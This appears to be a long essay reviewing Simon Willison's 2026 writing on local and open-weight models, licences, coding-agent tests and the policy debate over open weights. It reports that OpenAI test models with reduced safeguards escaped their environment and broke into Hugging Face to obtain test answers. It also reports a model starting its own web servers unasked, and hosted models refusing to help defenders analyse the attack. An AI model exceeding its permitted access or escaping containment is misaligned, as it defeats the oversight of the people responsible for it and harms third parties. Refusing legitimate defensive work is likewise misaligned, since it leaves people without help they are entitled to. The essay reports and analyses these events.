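| Qwen 3.8 27B | 27 billion (all) | 17GB | MacBook Pro M5 Max, DGX Spark | 15–30 |
| Ornith-1.0 35B | 35 billion (about 3 billion) | 20GB | not stated | 103 |
| Qwen3.5-397B, from disk | 397 billion (under 17 billion) | 209GB | MacBook Pro M3 Max, 48GB | 4.4 |
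| Kimi K2.5, from disk | 1 trillion (32 billion) | not stated | M4 Max, 128GB | 1.7 |

Willison's pelican drawing used 25,499 tokens and took 21 minutes. At 1.7 tokens per second, it would have taken more than four hours. A very large model can run on a laptop by reading experts from disk, but so far this is too slow for most work.

### Open weights that do not fit at home

Kimi K3 is larger still. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released its 2.8 trillion weights on 27 July 2026 as a 1.56TB download (*moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, Willison, 2026). That is twelve times the memory of Willison's newest laptop. GLM-5.2 is nearly as large, at 1.51TB, and Tencent's Hy4 Preview is the same size as Kimi K3.

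Nearly everyone has to use Kimi K3 through a hosting company rather than on their own hardware. Seven companies offered it through the marketplace OpenRouter on the day the weights came out, most at the same price as Moonshot. If Moonshot withdrew the model, the others could keep offering it. This makes users somewhat less dependent on a single company, which was one of Willison's concerns in 2023. The successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 55 on the Artificial Analysis index in October, three points below the leader, Claude Opus 5.5. Moonshot offered it as a hosted model first and promised the weights by 4 November.

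Kimi K3's licence matters more because the model is too large for almost anyone to run at home, so most users would depend on the large hosts that the licence restricts. It requires a company that sells access to models, and whose group revenue exceeds $20 million over 12 months, to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use. The previous Kimi licence made very large commercial users display the name "Kimi K2". Willison calls licences "janky" when they add unusual conditions to otherwise open terms, and has used the word for Meta's old Llama licences and Google's earlier Gemma terms. He gave Moonshot credit for calling the model "open weight" and never "open source".

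Willison prefers the Apache 2.0 licence, which covers Qwen 3.8 27B, Gemma 4 and Muse Glimmer. Meta returned to open weights in August 2026 with Muse Glimmer, which has 30 billion weights. Willison is fairly relaxed about the disputed matter of training data. In his 2025 review he called most of the leading Chinese models "fully open source" because of their licences, and added that, sadly, none of the companies had released their full training data.

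Willison also cares where training data comes from, and he calls models trained only on licensed or out-of-copyright text "vegan models". Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford trained talkie, a model with 13 billion weights, on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. Willison thinks the base version qualifies as vegan but the chat version falls just short, because its makers used Claude to judge its answers and generate practice conversations. Mr. Chatterbox, trained on Victorian books from the British Library, also needed conversations written by modern models, and Willison describes it as weak. When asked for the pelican SVG, talkie replied that someone had generated one in 1860. None of the models he has tried so far is both vegan and a useful assistant.

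### Reasons for running a model at home, and the limits

Willison's practical reasons for using local models are modest. He got small amounts of real work done offline during 2025, and a local model gives him a controlled setting for experiments like the addition test, since nobody can change it or connect it to a calculator without his knowledge. His most quoted reason is a plan to keep a couple of his favourite models on a USB stick in case civilization collapses. He told MIT Technology Review that this was like having "a weird, condensed, faulty version of Wikipedia" that could help him reboot society. After *How to run an LLM on your laptop* (Willison, 2025) appeared, Evan Hahn worked out that the text of the English Wikipedia takes 13.82GB, less than the 15GB of the model Mistral Small 3.2. The encyclopedia is the better first choice for that purpose, though a model can answer questions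 and write code, and both need a working computer.

The harder test of a local model for everyday programming is driving a coding agent, which lets the model read files, run commands and correct its own mistakes over many steps. At the end of 2025 Willison had yet to find a local model he trusted to do this. Couch ran a simple version of the test, in which the model had to find some lines of code and move them into a separate function without breaking the program. In December 2025 three local models failed all ten attempts. In April 2026 Gemma 4 26B-A4B and Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B each succeeded in nine of ten, and Gemma produced 53 tokens per second on a laptop with 48GB of memory.

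The jump is smaller than it looks. According to a footnote, Qwen 3 Coder 30B had already got seven of ten in the earlier round, though Couch thought it too slow for interactive use. Couch describes it as dense, but Alibaba's model of that name is a mixture of experts with 3 billion active weights, so it should have been fast. The test also has only one task, and GPT-5.4 got five of ten with minimal reasoning, which is not a fair measure of that model. Couch concludes that Gemma is good enough for small jobs on a flight of a couple of hours but "not even close" to Claude Opus 4.6 as a general coding partner. Willison had a similar result in August with Qwen 3.8 27B, which correctly explained how logins work in Datasette, his own software, and wrote and tested a small conversion script.

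Local models sometimes fail because of the software around them, so a single failed test may not reflect the model itself. Gerganov warned in March 2026 that a request passes through a long chain of components that different groups develop, including the agent program and the template that turns a conversation into the exact text the model expects. He thought that what users see is "with very high probability still broken in some subtle way". Days later, Google's Gemma 4 31B printed dashes in an endless loop on Willison's machine, but the same model drew a decent pelican through Google's own service.

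Hosted models have meanwhile kept their lead. The 2025 review has a section headed "The year local models got good, but cloud models got even better". In August 2026 Willison estimated that Qwen 3.8 27B would have competed with the best proprietary models a year earlier, which puts laptop models a year behind. *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months* (Willison, 24 November 2026) identifies the moments when models became able to do something new for him: reliable coding agents in November 2025, models that work persistently towards a goal in the summer of 2026, and good 3D modelling and game design that autumn. He credits hosted models with all three, and he now does much of his programming with Claude Fable 5.2.

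According to the same post, the US government placed Claude Fable 5 under export controls three days after Anthropic released it in June, and Willison could not use it again until 1 July. Nobody could have cut off his access to a model on his own laptop in this way, but in May he had rated the models that fit on a laptop "a lot weaker than the frontier".

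## The Hugging Face break-in and the open letters of 2026

Losing Claude Fable 5 in June was an inconvenience for Willison. A month later, Hugging Face found that hosted models would not help it investigate a break-in. OpenAI had been testing models with reduced safeguards, and the models left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face to get the test answers.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) came out on 16 July, before the company knew whose models were responsible. To analyze a log of more than 17,000 recorded events, the staff first tried hosted frontier models, the most capable ones available. The providers' guardrails blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack material and the guardrails could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, a news report from DeepLearning.AI, the hosted models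 were Anthropic's Claude Opus and Claude Fable.

Hugging Face then ran Z.ai's open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own machines to reconstruct the timeline, identify which credentials the intruder had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. Staff estimated that this took hours instead of the usual days. Because the model ran locally, the analysis sent no attack data or stolen credentials outside the company.

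GLM-5.2, with 753 billion weights, is too large for an ordinary personal computer. In the comments under the disclosure, one reader asked whether a smaller organisation could analyse such an attack with Qwen 3.6 27B, which fits on a laptop. Nobody answered the question, but someone replied that GLM-5.2 would run on four DGX Sparks. A copy compressed to 4 bits per weight would fit in their memory, since it takes about 377GB and four Sparks have 512GB between them. A small company could afford that hardware, but it is a much larger system than Willison's MacBook.

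### "Science fiction that happened"

In March 2023 Willison had set aside "science fiction scenarios" and worried about what people might do with a model. On 22 July 2026, the day after OpenAI admitted responsibility for the break-in, he published *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*. He had counted the word "marketing" 81 times in one online discussion of it, and he told people who suspected a publicity stunt to "pull your heads out of the sand", since Hugging Face would have to be part of the plot. He had seen a milder case himself in June, when Claude Fable set up its own web servers on his laptop to help debug a page layout. He now thought that models of this generation would pursue a goal by any route people left open, "even inadvertently".

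The incident also recalls the "paperclip" scenarios that Willison had set aside in April 2023, because the goal was so trivial. OpenAI (2026) wrote that its models were "hyperfocused" on the test and went to extreme lengths for "a rather narrow testing goal". The incident did not threaten humanity, and Hugging Face stopped the intrusion. Willison does not make the comparison or return to what he wrote in 2023. He uses the incident mostly to make an argument about the defenders.

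### The argument from asymmetry

Willison argues that hosted frontier models increasingly limit how much they help people secure their software, largely because the US government continues to threaten export controls. Claude Fable 5 would not proofread his post and passed him to a less capable model. Chinese open-weight models such as GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8 Max "appear to have none of these restrictions", and users could probably fine-tune away any that exist. Attackers can therefore get help from a capable model, while defenders who depend on hosted models may be refused. The restrictions are meant to make people safer, but Willison thinks "there's a risk that they are having the opposite effect".

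His description of the Chinese models is accurate for GLM-5.2 in security work but too broad otherwise. CAISI, the US Commerce Department's centre for testing AI, found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allow it to help develop working attacks. They block some sensitive biological questions, but fewer than American models block. CAISI adds that people who host an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards, however strong.

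The part about export controls is harder to support. Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model for computer security, because of its own concerns about misuse. It did this in April, two months before the government acted against Fable, so it would probably have kept strict guardrails without any threat from Washington. The threat may have made them stricter, but Willison offers no evidence of that. His complaint about the controls themselves is reasonable. Fable is more likely than Mythos to refuse to turn a known flaw into an attack, and he had the impression that officials did not understand this difference when they banned Fable.

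Willison was also infuriated that Hugging Face could not use OpenAI's models to fend off an attack by OpenAI's models. But he was guessing which companies' models had refused. If only Anthropic's models had refused, Hugging Face may never have tried OpenAI's.

Joshua Saxe, who writes about AI and security, starts from the same two facts but is more alarmed by the open-weight models. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, he too complains that defenders cannot get Mythos. But he expects criminals to buy access to near-frontier open-weight models on an underground market, as they already buy malware and stolen passwords. In June, Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) had reported that security researchers had similar worries, because GLM-5.2 rivalled Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on long tasks at roughly half the running cost.

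Willison takes the release of such models as given. Once GLM-5.2 is available to everyone, a strict guardrail on a hosted model does little to stop attackers and can seriously hinder defenders. That is a good reason to loosen the guardrails for defenders, but a much weaker reason to release the next model. The release would equip attackers too, and one successful investigation cannot show which side gains more.

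### Two replies

One reply is that the attacking models were closed, meaning their developer keeps the weights, and were running with reduced safeguards. Their behaviour counts against the idea that keeping weights inside a company is enough to prevent harm, though it is not evidence that releasing weights is safe. Anthropic's record also counts against that idea. On 30 July it disclosed three incidents involving its own models during security evaluations, and it later found a fourth.

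The break-in may even strengthen the case for caution about open weights. OpenAI had lowered its models' refusals and switched off the filters it uses for customers, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model can do the equivalent. Many people want such models. SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* (2026) repeats a count by the security vendor ThreatDown of more than 6,000 models on Hugging Face labelled as free of guardrails, with 22 million downloads in 30 days. (Some downloads are automated, and ThreatDown sells protection.) An open-weight model as capable as the ones OpenAI was testing would let many more people repeat the experiment, and some of them would intend a break-in.

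How soon that happens depends on how far open-weight models trail closed ones. The 2024 dispute lacked an estimate of this gap, but the UK's AI Security Institute now has one for computer security. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro perform like closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. The gap was 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

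Nathan Lambert, who has built open models, sees this delay as a useful buffer. In Interconnects' *Kimi K3* (2026) he makes nearly the same argument as Willison, that restricting open weights in the US would leave Americans with guarded models while everyone else used Chinese ones to probe their defences. He thought that even an open release of Mythos in July would have done relatively little harm. But he also writes that publishing the weights of a model that is alone at the frontier "poses serious risks", and he wants the strongest models to stay closed for several months first, a condition that Willison's post doesn't include.

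The other reply is that companies could give verified defenders access to hosted models without the usual guardrails, which would end the lockout without anyone releasing weights. OpenAI gave Hugging Face this access after the attack, through its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, and invited other defenders to apply. Diana Kelley, head of security at Noma Security, told SecureWorld that no frontier provider offered incident responders a verified route around the guardrails. Her claim seems too strong given OpenAI's programme, but the programme had not helped Hugging Face when the company needed it.

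Vetted access would have dealt with most of Willison's complaint. But it would not have kept the attack data and credentials inside Hugging Face, and it works only for organisations that have applied in time and been accepted by the provider. A government can also take a hosted model away at short notice, as happened with the controls on Fable. Kelley and Hugging Face both recommend keeping a self-hosted model as a backup, and Hugging Face adds that its experience is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". The incident supports this more modest position better than it supports Willison's suspicion that the constraints do more harm than good.

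### The letter from 235 companies

US officials had meanwhile been considering limits on Chinese models. According to an Axios report that Lambert quotes, one idea was to let American companies host them only if they could guarantee security and accepted liability for breaches. Such a rule could have made it difficult for Hugging Face to use GLM-5.2.

Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated 24 July, was an attempt to prevent such restrictions. Willison counted 235 companies that had signed by early August, including NVIDIA and Amazon. Google and OpenAI signed over the first weekend. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reported that this left Anthropic as the only frontier lab to decline.

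The signatories argue that open weights let startups, universities and public institutions build on advanced models without training their own, and keep customers from depending on one provider. They also say relying on a few closed models creates "single points of failure". They ask the government to widen access to computing power, invest in shared datasets and testing tools, and avoid "premature restrictions". The letter does not mention China, although Chinese companies make most of the leading open-weight models.

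On misuse, the signatories accept that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because the developer loses control of them and modified copies are hard to trace or reverse. They answer, as Willison does, that defenders need models comparable to the attackers'. They add that many outside researchers can find and fix flaws in an open model, as programmers do with open-source software. The comparison is imperfect because attackers, unlike people who install security updates for protection, have no reason to replace a compliant model with a safer one.

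### Anthropic's answer

Anthropic replied on 27 July with *Our position on open-weights models*. In it, chief executive Dario Amodei writes that Anthropic "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He calls models without dangerous capabilities a public good and agrees with much of the letter. He thinks banning American businesses from using Chinese models would shield US AI companies from competition and do nothing about criminals, who are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses.

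Amodei's main fear is that an authoritarian government will build stronger models than the United States has, whether or not it publishes them. His second is misuse, where he thinks open weights may be riskier than closed models, for much the same reasons as Harris. He wants to keep powerful chips and chipmaking equipment out of China, crack down on large-scale distillation, and require safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed.

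He also challenges the asymmetry argument because he doubts that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He gives the example of biology, where a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while defending against it would take years even if things went well. In computer security, a defender with the attacker's model can look for the same flaws and repair them, but having the same model does not by itself protect people from a virus. Willison's reasoning about Hugging Face therefore does not carry over to biological weapons.

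Amodei's proposal may be less permissive than his opening suggests. He does not say what should happen to a model that fails the tests. If it could not be released, the tests would be a much bigger obstacle for open-weight developers, because a realistic test of their models has to assume that users will remove the guardrails. He mentions research on "modular training strategies" as a possible remedy. Both camps have money at stake, since NVIDIA sells the chips that run open-weight models and Anthropic sells access to closed ones.

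### Distillation

Distillation means training one model on the output of another, as the Stanford team did when it made Alpaca. The letter's signatories defend it as a widely used technique, but they accept that companies may need legal protection against unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models. Amodei says he supports the same remedy, "targeted legal and commercial frameworks". There is more disagreement about how serious the problem is. Amodei believes that distillation can bring Chinese models to within a few months of American ones, while Lambert thinks it made at most a relatively small contribution to Kimi K3. If Lambert is right, a crackdown would not hold Chinese developers back much.

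Willison was surprised that the letter supported distillation, but he had shown some sympathy for the practice on 20 July, when he wrote about a proposal by the technology analyst Ben Thompson. Thompson wants a US law that would treat collecting training data as fair use and bar terms of service that forbid distillation. Willison called the proposal interesting and wrote of the "hypocrisy" of labs that ban distillation after training on unlicensed data themselves. He did not say whether he wanted the law passed.

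### Pacing the Frontier

A third statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, appeared on 28 July, signed by 1,324 AI company employees by Willison's count. They expect that AI may soon automate AI research, and they see a real risk that progress will then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. Competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, so they ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who reprints the text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, stresses that the signatories are asking to prepare for a slowdown and are not calling for one now.

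Amodei signed the statement, and Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed it, so OpenAI backed both of the month's open letters. The employees' text does not mention open weights, but any agreement to slow down would have to include developers who publish their weights, many of them Chinese, or the other developers would have little reason to keep to it.

### What Willison endorsed

On 2 August, Willison (2026) summarized all three texts in *Open letters about AI development*, adding few opinions of his own. He read the companies' letter as an attempt to counter a ban or limits based on "safety" concerns (the quotation marks are his) and called this "a reasonable consideration given what happened to Claude Fable 5". With that remark he endorsed the worry behind the letter, but not necessarily its claims about security.

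He also sympathized with the employees' fears. He listed signs that AI was already speeding up AI development, including that Anthropic produces 80% of its code with its own coding agent, and wrote that "you can see why people are taking that risk more seriously". He did not say whether he supported their request to the government.

Willison summarised Anthropic's warnings about authoritarian governments, cyberattacks and biological attacks, its call to act against distillation, and its denial that it wants a ban. He left out its proposal for mandatory testing and Amodei's doubt that access favours defenders. That doubt is the most direct objection to what Willison had argued eleven days earlier.

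On 27 July Willison had also discussed the week's events on Oxide and Friends, the podcast where he had answered Harris in 2024. His note on the episode, *Oxide and Friends* (2026), lists Soviet research on the Marburg virus among the topics, but he does not say there how much he thinks open weights add to biological or cyber risk.

Washington "debated a ban" on open weights that summer and "declined it", according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). Mozilla was one of the letter's signatories.

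### GLM-5.3

In August Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 but held back the weights while selected partners tried the model. Baptista and Chen, reporting for Reuters, quote Gabriel Wagner of the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, who knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese lab had publicly given safety as the reason for such a delay. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai released the weights after two weeks of checks. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded to the launch by warning about open-weight models with cyber skills at or near the state of the art. His company had signed the letter in support of open weights less than a month earlier.

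The best evidence for that concern came on 29 September from Anthropic's red team, which tests models for dangerous abilities. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports results for several models on 100 tasks from an internal benchmark of exploitation, which means turning a known software flaw into a working attack. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 4% of trials and Claude Mythos Preview in 6%. Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2, the model that had helped Hugging Face, never succeeded. Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests.

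Four per cent is a low rate, and Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but CAISI had also found GLM-5.3 to be the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks. Anyone could now download something close to Mythos, which Anthropic had restricted in April because it expected this ability to spread. The restriction gave trusted defenders roughly five months, in which they used Mythos to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Holding the model back was therefore useful even though others caught up. Willison does not consider this benefit in his July post. Fasano and colleagues agree with him that defenders can use GLM-5.3 too.

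Nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 by 6 October, more than a month after the weights came out. Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that Lambert cited this when arguing against restrictions on open models. This is somewhat reassuring, but victims often cannot tell which model an attacker used. Hugging Face had a log of more than 17,000 events and still did not know which model was involved until OpenAI came forward.

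Willison quoted the 4% and 6% figures on his blog without comment the day Anthropic published them. On 23 November he reported that Z.ai was withholding the weights of GLM-5.4 until it had completed "necessary safety hardening". He did not comment on that explanation either, but he criticized the bicycle in the model's drawing of a pelican. By the reasoning of his July post, people who download the weights will probably be able to remove the hardening by fine-tuning.
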